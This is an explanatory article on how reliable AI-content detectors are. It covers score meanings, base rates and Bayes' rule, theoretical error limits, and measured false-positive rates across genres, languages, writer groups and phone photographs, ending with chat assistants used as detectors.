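# Judging whether content is authentic: base rates, error costs and when an AI model should give a verdict

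## What an authenticity verdict says and how it can be wrong

AI-content detection means judging, from a finished essay, photograph, video or voice recording, whether a generative AI model made it. Several companies sell software for this, mostly for text, and many people ask a chat assistant instead. Both kinds of tool are detectors, and both get some items wrong. How useful a verdict is depends on the detector's error rates, how common AI-made items are among the ones it judges, and how much a mistake harms the people involved.

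### What "98%" could mean

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) bases an analysis of detection on the example of a teacher who pastes a student's essay into a detector and sees "98% AI-generated". Most people will read this as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay. It could also be the share of sentences that look AI-written, or a raw model score that the software has rescaled to look like a probability.

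Vendors mean different things by the percentage a detector reports. GPTZero's help page defines it as the model's confidence in its classification of the entire text, so "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote every sentence. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* defines it as the share of "qualifying text", meaning sentences of ordinary prose in paragraphs, that the model judges likely to be AI-generated. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) also describes a share, so 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages are AI-generated. A teacher may not notice the difference at 98%, but it matters a great deal at 50%. As Adam points out in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* on GPTZero's blog, "50% AI" could mean an even chance that the document as a whole is AI-generated, or that AI wrote half of it.

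A detector's percentage is the share of a text that it judged to be AI-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) therefore treats the percentages from its trials as detector outputs, not established proportions of AI text. Turnitin does not show scores from 1% to 19% because its testing found more false positives in that range.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a raw score in *IdeaLens*. In August 2026, Pangram's detector flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. The researchers ran the op-ed through their own detector, which is designed to identify where a text's ideas came from, and got a "probability" of 98.3%. Their cut-off for calling a text AI-made was 86.3%, set so that the detector flags 1% of the human-written documents in a calibration set. A text scoring 80% would therefore count as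 human, which would be odd if 80% were the chance that AI was responsible, but not if it is just a position on a scale. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes more generally that people often take such scores for the model's degree of certainty, which can mislead them.

### Four questions behind one label

Even a teacher who knows what kind of number is on the screen may be asking something the detector does not address. "Is this authentic?" can stand for at least four questions:

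- Was an AI model involved?
- Did a model produce most of the content?
- Does the content show something that happened?
- Did a person break a rule?

These questions often have different answers. Druckenmiller replied to the flag with "Of course I used AI", so nobody disputed the model's involvement. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece by saying it reflected the author's original argument. His defense is about whose ideas they were and what the newspaper permits, and a correct flag on the prose doesn't settle either question. Rajendhran and colleagues also tested the reverse case by having people write 50 stories from scratch, following outlines of stories that an AI had made up. Pangram's detector flagged 8% of these stories and *IdeaLens* flagged 68%. The two detectors can both be working properly despite this gap, because people wrote the words but an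 AI invented the plots.

Judging a photograph can involve asking what happened as well as how the image was made. Phones ordinarily use an algorithm to merge several exposures into one picture. In 2024 IPTC, a body that sets standards for news metadata, added the label "computational capture" to distinguish such pictures from AI-generated and AI-edited ones. That distinction has since become harder to maintain. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* shows a distant deer at 100x zoom, sharpened by a diffusion model (the type of model behind most image generators) running on the phone. The model produced some of the fine detail, but the deer was real. Conversely, an unedited photograph of one riot captioned as another involves no AI but misleads viewers.

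Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* why Google stopped sorting images into "AI" and "not AI" and now separates media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it. One reason is that when only synthetic images are labelled, people wrongly infer that all unlabelled images are real. The proof is provided by Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Google tells users that these credentials do not establish whether a photo is real or fake.

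When a student writes an essay and a chatbot polishes it, whether a detector is wrong to flag it depends on how "AI-generated" is defined. This is one reason measured error rates for mixed text vary so much. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, ask whether minimally polished text should count as AI-generated at all, and report that twelve detectors often flagged it. Detector makers classify such text differently. Pangram's detector flagged 54.6% of human essays to which a language model had made only minor corrections, according to Rajendhran and colleagues. The detector for mathematical papers presented in *SnapJudge* (2026) has a separate class for AI-polished text, but its public demo merges that class with the human one.

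In Schnell's formulation, Z is the full history of how a document was produced and X is the finished text. Whoever assembled the detector's training data used some rule g to reduce that history to a label, Y = g(Z). The detector predicts Y from X, and it can do so almost perfectly even when g has little to do with what the teacher wants to know.

A teacher usually wants to know whether a student broke a rule. Schnell breaks that inference into steps, from a statistical resemblance to a claim about what sort of source produced the text, then to a claim about what this student did, and finally to a claim that the student broke the rules. Each step needs new evidence. A detector may correctly flag the work of a student who used a grammar tool that the course allows, even though the student did nothing wrong. Turnitin likewise leaves decisions about misconduct to human judgment and the institution's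 policies. In medicine, *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* similarly separates a test's ability to find parasites in the blood from its ability to show that malaria is making a feverish patient ill. Where infection is common, a patient can carry the parasite and have a fever from something else.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Counting errors requires a fixed definition of "AI-made". We assume that this definition is settled for the purpose at hand, and that every item is either AI-made or authentic.

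Most detectors work as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes. The detector gives each item a number, the *score*, and compares it with a cut-off, the *threshold*. If the score is at or above the threshold, the verdict is "AI-made" (a *positive* or *flag*); otherwise it is "authentic" (a *negative*).

An authenticity verdict can wrongly flag an authentic item as AI-made (a false positive, or *false accusation*) or wrongly pass an AI-made item as authentic (a false negative, or *false reassurance*). A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-made items that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of authentic items that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging an item lowers the false-positive rate and usually the sensitivity too. Either figure means little without the other, because a vendor can nearly always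 improve one by worsening the other.

Both rates give the probability of a verdict when the truth is known, but the teacher knows only the verdict and needs the probability that it is right. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that really are AI-made, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged items that really are authentic. Both depend on the *base rate*, or prevalence, which is the share of AI-made items among those the detector actually judges. Doctors also start from a base rate. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of a common form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of south Indians over 40. A patient from that group who walks into a general eye clinic has about a 2.5% chance of having the disease before any examination.

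The *likelihood ratio* connects the two pairs. It is how many times more probable a result is if the item is AI-made than if it is authentic. For a flag, it equals the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate.

### From error rates to the worth of a verdict

Write A for "AI-made", H for "authentic" and + for a flag. The definition of conditional probability gives two equations:

P(A | +) = P(+ | A) × P(A) / P(+)

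P(H | +) = P(+ | H) × P(H) / P(+)

Divide one by the other and P(+), the overall chance of a flag, drops out:

P(A | +) / P(H | +) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(+ | A) / P(+ | H)]

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged item is AI-made equal the odds before the test times the likelihood ratio. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

The running example is an invented detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Its flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which is strong evidence by medical standards. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, clinicians commonly want a ratio of at least 3 before they consider a positive diagnosis. A negative result has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so it cuts the odds that the content is AI-generated to about a tenth of what they were.

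Let the detector judge 10,000 items of which 1% are AI-made. There are 100 AI-made items, and it flags 90 of them. There are 9,900 authentic items, and it flags 99 of those. Of the 189 flags, more than half are false accusations. The odds form gives the same answer: 1/99 × 90 is about 0.91, which is a probability of 48%. Here is the same detector at four base rates, with counts per 10,000 items:

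| Base rate | AI-made, flagged | Authentic, flagged | Positive predictive value | AI-made, missed | Authentic, passed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 | 9,801 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% | 100 | 8,910 | 99% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 500 | 4,950 | 91% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 10 | 99.9% | 900 | 990 | 52% |

As AI-made items become more common, a detector's flags become more reliable and its passes less reliable. At a base rate of 1%, a pass is almost always right, but a flag is right only about half the time. At 90%, a flag is almost always right, but nearly half of the items that pass as "authentic" are AI-made. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same pattern for diseases. It treats sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) as stable for practical purposes while prevalence changes.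 That is a bigger assumption for AI detectors, because whatever makes AI content more common, such as a new model, may also change how easy it is to spot.

The detector is still useful at a 1% base rate. A flag raises the probability from 1% to 48%, which is enough to justify looking further but not punishing anyone. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. At the same base rate, the detector gives the right verdict on 98.9% of items, while one that never flags anything is right on 99%.

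When fakes are rare, the positive predictive value depends mostly on the false-positive rate. At a 1% base rate, raising the running detector's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts the positive predictive value from 48% to only about 50%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% instead lifts it to about 65%. Schnell's example has a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% base rate, 10,000 essays produce 95 correct flags and 495 false accusations, so a flag is right about 16% of the time. If half of the essays are AI-made, the same detector's flags are right 95% of the time.

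For the teacher's 98% to be a real probability, the evidence in the text must bring the odds that the essay is AI-made to 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. That takes a likelihood ratio of 49 in a class where half of the essays are AI-made, and 4,851 in a class where 1% are. A flag from a detector with 90% sensitivity would reach the higher ratio only if the detector wrongly flagged about one authentic essay in 5,400. A score far above the threshold can be stronger evidence than a flag alone, since borderline cases are flagged too. But the user can know how much stronger only if somebody has checked how often authentic essays score that high.

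Any percentage that a vendor presents as a probability also depends on the base rate. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often they prove right. GPTZero, for instance, says that its error rate is below 2% when it reports being "highly confident". Such a match holds for the mix of documents on which the vendor checked it. As Schnell notes, a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not give correct probabilities in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer, though users who can estimate the new base rate can apply a standard correction.

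### The overlap no detector can remove

Some of these errors come from flaws in the software, and better software will remove them. Others occur because people and models sometimes produce the same content.

Suppose only three essays are possible. Human writers produce them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an AI model produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A detector given all six probabilities should label the first essay human and the third AI, and choose at random for the second. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, it will still be wrong 20% of the time. No detector can do better, because this one already uses all the information there is about the two sources.

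The general result uses the *total variation distance*, or TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text can come from both. In the example it is 0.6. Schnell shows that with equal prior probabilities the smallest average error any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

For each text, the best detector picks the likelier source, so it is wrong when the text came from the other one. Summing the smaller of the two probabilities over all texts gives the overlap between the sources, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance (TV). If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the detector's error rate is half this overlap, or (1 − TV)/2. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this distance in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to argue that detection must get harder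 as models come to write more like people.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' formulation, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, whatever threshold it uses. The detector in the running example therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89. A probability of exactly 100% that a single essay is AI-written would require the even stronger condition that no human could have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

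More evidence can change the limit. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a set of independent samples from one source, such as many posts from one social media account. As samples accumulate, the total variation distance (TV) between the two possible sets approaches 1 exponentially fast, as long as the two sources are not identical. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is measured on a single sample, so halving that distance roughly quadruples the amount of text needed. For a single essay, Schnell cautions that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but it is not guaranteed to reduce the error to zero, because that depends on how human and machine writing differ as the text goes on.

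Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out how text length affects detectors whose score is an average over tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Averages over few tokens vary widely, so human and AI scores overlap. With n tokens, the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as long as the text keeps the same character throughout. They also tested Binoculars, an openly available detector, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. It caught 10.5% of AI passages of 10 tokens, 29% at 100 tokens and 59% at 200. A threshold that suits long text can also produce many false positives on short text. When they set the threshold on human passages of 200 tokens and applied it to passages of 10, Binoculars flagged 29.4% of the human writing. Given these results, vendors' minimum lengths, such as Turnitin's 300 words, make sense.

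All of this treats "human writing" as one source, which it plainly is not. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, models a university where each student has a separate style that the assessor does not know. Some students will happen to write very much as the AI does. If a share s of them lie within a TV of δ from the AI's output, the average false-positive rate must be at least

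s × (sensitivity − δ)

If 10% of students are within 0.05 of the AI, any detector that catches 80% of AI essays will also falsely flag at least 7.5% of authentic ones. If the false-positive rate must stay at or below 1% for every individual student, and even one student is that close to the AI, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

The inequality is sound, but how much it matters depends on s, which Garland acknowledges nobody has measured. Garland thinks 5% to 20% is plausible at diverse universities, largely because detectors in a 2023 study wrongly flagged 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. This is weak support, since a crude detector can flag authentic essays that a better one would pass. Recent results suggest a smaller overlap, at least on benchmark texts. Across 19 benchmarks of fully human and fully AI documents, Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram's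 detector averaged 97.3% sensitivity with a 0.3% false-positive rate. Under Garland's inequality, those figures imply that at most about one writer in 300 lies within 0.05 of the AI. A particular class may contain more such writers than the benchmarks do, especially if the assignment is short and formulaic or many students are writing in a second language.

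## Measuring how often a detector errs

A detector's error rates differ between restaurant reviews, student essays and essays in Spanish, and a published rate describes only the material the tester chose. A teacher deciding how far to trust a flag therefore needs rates measured on writing like the students' own. The false-positive rate is easier to measure than the false-negative rate, because archives are full of writing that almost certainly involved no AI.

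### Testing on items older than generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Few people had used a language model to write an essay before then, so a tester can count every flag on an older essay as a false positive. A school that still has older essays can measure a detector's false positive rate for its own assignments and kind of student.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, did this with 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so three of the six admissions cycles effectively predate it.

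They ran the essays through GPTZero's and Pangram's detectors. Both sort documents into "AI", "mixed" and "human", and GPTZero adds a confidence level. These are the false-positive rates for 2020, 2021 and 2022, in that order:

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
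| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 1.3%, 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8%, 0.6%, 1.0% | 4.0%, 2.9%, 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

Both detectors rarely label an authentic essay "AI", but false accusations become roughly ten times as common if "mixed" also counts as a flag. This program banned all use of generative AI from 2023, so an admissions officer might well have wanted to act on "mixed" labels. Doing so with Pangram's detector would have meant accusing about one in eight of the 2022 applicants.

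The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant had five essays that could be falsely flagged. If each essay independently has probability p of being falsely flagged, the probability of at least one false flag in five essays is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For p = 2.8% this gives 13%, close to the observed 11.9%. On the same assumption, a student who hands in 40 honest essays over a degree has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag if the rate per essay is 0.1%.

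How a tester prepares the files also affects the results. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting codes before running the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six cycles, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A school that tests a detector on clean text and then uploads raw files may see more flags than it expected from the test.

GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software, but this probably didn't bias the results much, since its competitor's "AI" label did slightly better. The essays were private, so neither company is likely to have trained its detector on them.

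Text written before ChatGPT isn't always clean human writing. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused*, collected Kazakh web pages, news and encyclopedia entries from before ChatGPT and read a sample of 52 passages. Only 33 were sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation, which is much older than ChatGPT. People's writing may also have changed since 2022. If they have picked up habits from chatbots, testing a detector on old essays will understate its false-positive rate today.

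### How many items a claim needs

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran 192 old résumés through several detectors. GPTZero's and Pangram's detectors flagged none, but that doesn't prove they never flag an honest résumé.

Suppose the true false-positive rate is p. The probability that n independent authentic items all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 5% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the p that solves

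(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Even if a detector flags none of 192 authentic résumés, its true false positive rate could still be about 1.6%. At that rate, a recruiter who screened 10,000 honest applicants would wrongly flag 160. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 authentic items with no flags. A claim of below 0.1% requires about 3,000, and a claim of below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

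Checking 3,000 text passages would cost about $70 to $170, based on Jabarian and Imas's test, where the average cost per passage was 2 cents with Pangram and 6 cents with GPTZero. Finding enough independent passages is harder than paying for the checks. Three thousand essays by the same 100 students contain much less information than 3,000 essays by different people, because a writer who triggers the detector once may well do so again.

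When a test produces some false flags, the tester can report a range for the true error rate. In the admissions archive, GPTZero wrongly gave its high-confidence "AI" label to 1.4% of the 2022 applicants, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 2.2%.

Setting a threshold also takes a large sample. Ozaman chose thresholds that flagged 1% of 391 human passages, or about four. With so few flagged, the true rate of false positives could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

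### Four text detectors on 1,992 passages

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors, from GPTZero, OriginalityAI and Pangram. They also tested an open-source detector, a version of the language model RoBERTa that OpenAI had trained to recognize the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. The human texts were 1,992 passages from before 2020. For each passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart of similar length.

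Each cell below gives the false-positive rate, followed by the false-negative rate (one minus the sensitivity) for whichever AI model the detector missed most often:

| Genre and number of human passages | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, 200 | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 31% / 51% |
| Restaurant reviews, 100 | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 0.8% / 2.0% | 52% / 33% |
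| Blogs, 200 | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% | 0% / 1.0% | 65% / 29% |
| News, 300 | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 0.1% / 0.3% | 78% / 14% |
| Novels, 1,000 | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% | 53% / 22% |
| Résumés, 192 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 69% / 13% |

The commercial detectors did well, and Pangram's did best. Most of their errors were on reviews, the shortest texts. Some of the rates are very uncertain. For example, Pangram's 0.8% on 100 restaurant reviews amounts to less than one review, presumably because the figure averages four comparisons, one for each AI model.

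These rates also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same texts they were testing. For each detector and genre, they picked the threshold that gave the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, and a buyer wouldn't know in advance which threshold was best for new texts.

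Jabarian and Imas also report results at fixed thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram's detector flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, which suggests a true false positive rate below about 0.15%. It missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero's error rates were almost the same as with fitted thresholds, because nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1. OriginalityAI's detector missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, though with fitted thresholds it had missed no more than 4.5% in any genre. It gave many AI-written novel excerpts scores that were below 0.5 but still higher than those of the human excerpts, so a threshold of 0.5 missed them, while a threshold of 0.003 separated the two groups.

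The RoBERTa results are hard to believe. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 95% of the human passages. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* used what appears to be the same OpenAI model on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and the model flagged fewer than 2%. Differences in genre seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. One of the two teams may have read the model's output labels the wrong way round. Either way, the result is not evidence about commercial products.

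Passages under 50 words were harder to classify. On these, GPTZero's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of human reviews and Pangram's about 2%. Pangram's detector missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but all the rates for short news are multiples of one ninth, so this was probably two passages out of nine.

### AI-made test items and mixed authorship

A tester can't measure a detector's sensitivity from an archive, because nobody knows for certain which of the recent essays in it are AI-made. Isley and colleagues don't estimate sensitivity for this reason. To measure it, the tester has to generate AI items, and the result applies to the models, prompts and amount of disguise the tester used.

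Detectors can miss much more AI text when it has been disguised. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero's detector missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten passages, depending on the genre and the AI model. OriginalityAI's missed up to 21%, and Pangram's up to 5%.

An unfamiliar model can have a similar effect. Ozaman trained a detector on Kazakh text from four widely used models. The detector caught at least 97% of the output of every global model in the test, including two not seen in training, but only 47% and 63% of the output of two models built for Kazakh. Both Kazakh models are small and derived from Meta's Llama, so their size or origin may matter more than their specialization.

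The most awkward items are those that a person and a model wrote together. A tester has to count each of them as either authentic or AI-made, and this choice can decide the result. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, start from 916 student essays older than ChatGPT and define eight levels of AI involvement:

- The student wrote the essay alone.
- A model corrected the grammar and style.
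- A model rewrote the essay but kept its content.
- A model wrote the essay from a summary of the student's points.
- A model wrote it from such a summary and the assignment.
- A model wrote it from the assignment alone.
- Another model then rewrote that AI essay.
- A paraphrasing tool disguised it.

A school's policy sets a cutoff somewhere on this list. Everything above the cutoff is acceptable and counts as authentic, so flagging it is a false positive. Gehring and Paaßen varied the cutoff and measured how well four research detectors could enforce each policy.

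When only unaided essays were acceptable, the four detectors did fairly well, with AUCs between 0.87 and 0.94. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI-made item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the policy also allowed a model to correct or rewrite a student's essay, sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate fell for all four, often to nearly zero. Essays polished by a model score much like essays written by one, so to avoid flagging the polished ones, a school must raise the threshold so far that most fully AI-written essays pass too.

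These were all research detectors, and the models behind the essays, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are now old. But newer work has found similar results. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, built a detector that measures how much easier each token is to predict from all the preceding text than from the preceding token alone. They took 936 human drafts from an existing dataset, along with versions that AI models had edited increasingly heavily, and counted every version as human. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 79% of AI texts when the human drafts were unedited, and 52% when they were heavily edited. Pangram's commercial detector, as mentioned above, flagged more than half of human essays with only minor AI corrections.

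A school that allows students to use a grammar tool should include essays corrected with that tool among the authentic essays it uses to test a detector. If it tests only on unaided essays, the false-positive rate it measures won't apply to most of the students it judges.

### Whether some writers get more false flags

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) is the best-known evidence of this and the source of the 61.3% false-positive rate that Garland relies on. The usual explanation is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often write predictably.

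This result is now mostly of historical interest. It dates from the same period as the classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 and later withdrew amid problems with accuracy. Later that year, Turnitin told Liang and colleagues in a reply that its own detector showed a significant difference only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

Later evidence on second-language writers is mixed but mostly reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero's detector had a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had to submit an English test score. Since the detector flagged fewer than 1% of applicants from before ChatGPT, this comparison rests on a few dozen people at most. That is enough to rule out a gap close to the one found in 2023, but it may not be enough to rule out a doubled rate. Ozaman cites two further studies from 2026. Stowe and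 colleagues again found that detectors penalize non-native writers, while Al Ali and colleagues repeated the test in Czech and found no systematic bias.

Autistic writers have reported false accusations too, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tested whether detectors flag their writing more often. The researchers compared posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% from the general ones. After the researchers adjusted for length and several other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds were 50% higher.

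The difference is statistically solid but small, at about 50 extra flags per 10,000 posts. It may understate the real gap, because each set of forums must contain some writers from the other group. The difference may also come from the topics people discuss on these forums, and some of the recent posts may really be AI-made. Perplexity doesn't explain it, since the two groups' posts were about equally predictable. A 2026 product may not have the same bias as a 2019 detector, but the method would work just as well on it.

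Even a modest difference in false-positive rates between groups changes how often a flag is right. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-made, the example detector's flags are right 91% of the time if its false-positive rate is 1%, but only 83% of the time for a group of students whose rate is 2%. The share of flags that are false accusations nearly doubles. This difference is hard to find by testing, because a tester needs about 2,300 authentic texts from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two rates.

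### Thresholds that stop working elsewhere

A vendor sets a detector's threshold on one collection of texts, and customers use it on others. To measure the effect, Tang and colleagues set their detector's threshold on English texts so that it would flag at most 5% of human writing, then applied it to human texts in eight languages. It flagged 11.8% of the Spanish texts, 11.3% of the Arabic and 10.7% of the German. It stayed under the target only in Chinese, at 4.6%.

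A detector's false-positive rate can also change between collections of texts in the same language. Tang and colleagues set thresholds for eight detectors in the same way and tested them on a different collection of English texts, where the false-positive rates ranged from 3.9% to 30.2%. Binoculars, the openly available detector that Janga and Zhan tested on short passages, had the highest rate, up from 3.8% on new texts from the original collection.

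In Spanish, the detector still gave most AI texts higher scores than human ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Its scores had shifted, so setting a new threshold using Spanish human writing would bring the false positives back down. An institution can do this with its own archive by choosing the highest false-positive rate it will accept and setting the threshold to match.

In other cases the detector can no longer tell human text from AI text, so no threshold helps. Ozaman ran five freely available detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 human passages in Kazakh. The worst flagged 81.4% of them and, on average, gave human passages higher scores than AI ones. Another flagged 59% of the human passages overall and 80% of the student essays. A third flagged nothing, human or AI. When Ozaman reset the thresholds on Kazakh writing to allow about 1% false positives, none of the five caught more than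 1.3% of the AI text.

Ozaman read the sample and found that some of the human passages were defective, but the worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound ones, so the defects don't explain the failure. A detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh did far better. At its default threshold, it flagged 7.6% of human passages. After Ozaman reset the threshold using other human writing in Kazakh, it flagged 0.8% and still caught almost 99% of the text from the models whose output it was trained on.

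The risk with Kazakh text comes from free tools that accept any language and return a score without a warning. GPTZero, OriginalityAI and Pangram don't list Kazakh as a supported language, and Turnitin returns no AI report for it, so their products did not cause these failures.

### False alarms on phone photographs

Image detectors have the same problem with thresholds, and the evidence for them is worse. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) collected about 935,000 real smartphone photographs from the web and ran twelve research detectors on 9,115 of them, except for one slow detector that they ran on only 738. Eleven of the detectors were published methods, and the twelfth was their own variant of one of these. Most of the twelve had achieved an AUC above 0.9 in the papers that introduced them.

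The researchers set each detector's threshold at the point where it makes both kinds of error equally often. They did this once with images from an older kind of generator, of the sort common around 2019, and once with images from a 2026 competition that includes modern AI models. These are the false-positive rates for the five detectors that looked usable with the old threshold:

| Detector | Real photos flagged, threshold from older AI images | Real photos flagged, threshold from modern AI images |
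|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39% |
| IAPL | 2.1% | 89% |
| Effort | 3.6% | 91% |
| CLIP-RB | 6.1% | 43% |
| CNNDetection | 10.5% | 17% |

Both columns use the same photographs and detectors. With the modern thresholds, each of the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of real photos.

This happens mainly because these detectors can't recognize modern AI images. On the competition images, the best of them had an AUC of 0.62, and five did worse than chance. At a 5% false-positive rate, none caught more than 13.5% of the AI images. If a detector can't separate real images from AI images, the threshold that equalizes its two error rates will flag roughly half of the real images in the calibration set, whatever cameras took them. This partly explains the high rates in the right-hand column. The low rates on the left are no better, because UnivFD catches almost no modern AI images at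 its old threshold.

Phones now process photographs with neural networks, and a detector may mistake this processing for generation. The photos in von Stryk and Keuper's collection are not enough to determine whether this happens. Of 12 detectors, two flagged photos from phones with heavier processing more often, four flagged them less often, and six showed no clear difference. But most of the photos came from phones made before 2018. Only 212 of those that the researchers could date came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the test does not cover phones like the Pixel 10. The researchers also relied on camera data stored in the files to infer that the photos were real, and people can copy or forge that data.

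Commercial image detectors may be much better than these twelve, as they are for text. *LAION-Mobile* doesn't include any.

### Reading a vendor's accuracy claim

Vendors often advertise a single number. Ozaman quotes a company whose detector Kazakh universities use, and which says it has "reduced" false positives "to 1%". A buyer can find out what such a number is worth by asking the following questions:

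- Does the vendor give both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, at the same threshold? A figure for overall accuracy can't replace them.
- Did the vendor fix the threshold before the test, and is it the one the product uses?
- Which labels count as a flag? Some products show users "mixed" or low-confidence results that the advertised rate leaves out.
- How many authentic items did the test include, and by how many different people? If there were no false positives, three divided by the number of items gives the highest rate that the test leaves open.
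- How does the vendor know that those items are authentic? A date before November 2022 is good evidence for text. A contributor's word is weaker.
- Do the test items resemble the buyer's in language, genre and length, and did the files go through the same preparation?
- Which AI models made the other items, and did anyone try to disguise them?
- On which side did the vendor count human writing that AI had corrected or polished?
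- Is the rate per document or per person?
- Who ran the test, and could the detector have trained on the same items?

If the vendor can't answer, the buyer can still run several hundred documents from before ChatGPT through the product and count the flags.

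## Measuring chat assistants used as detectors

Chat assistants don't come with a published error rate for detecting AI content. In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine Granta, which published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue that Granta was only a few months early, because the newest models now recognize AI text about as well as specialized detectors. But Granta didn't know how often Claude wrongly flags human stories, so it couldn't tell how much to trust the answer.

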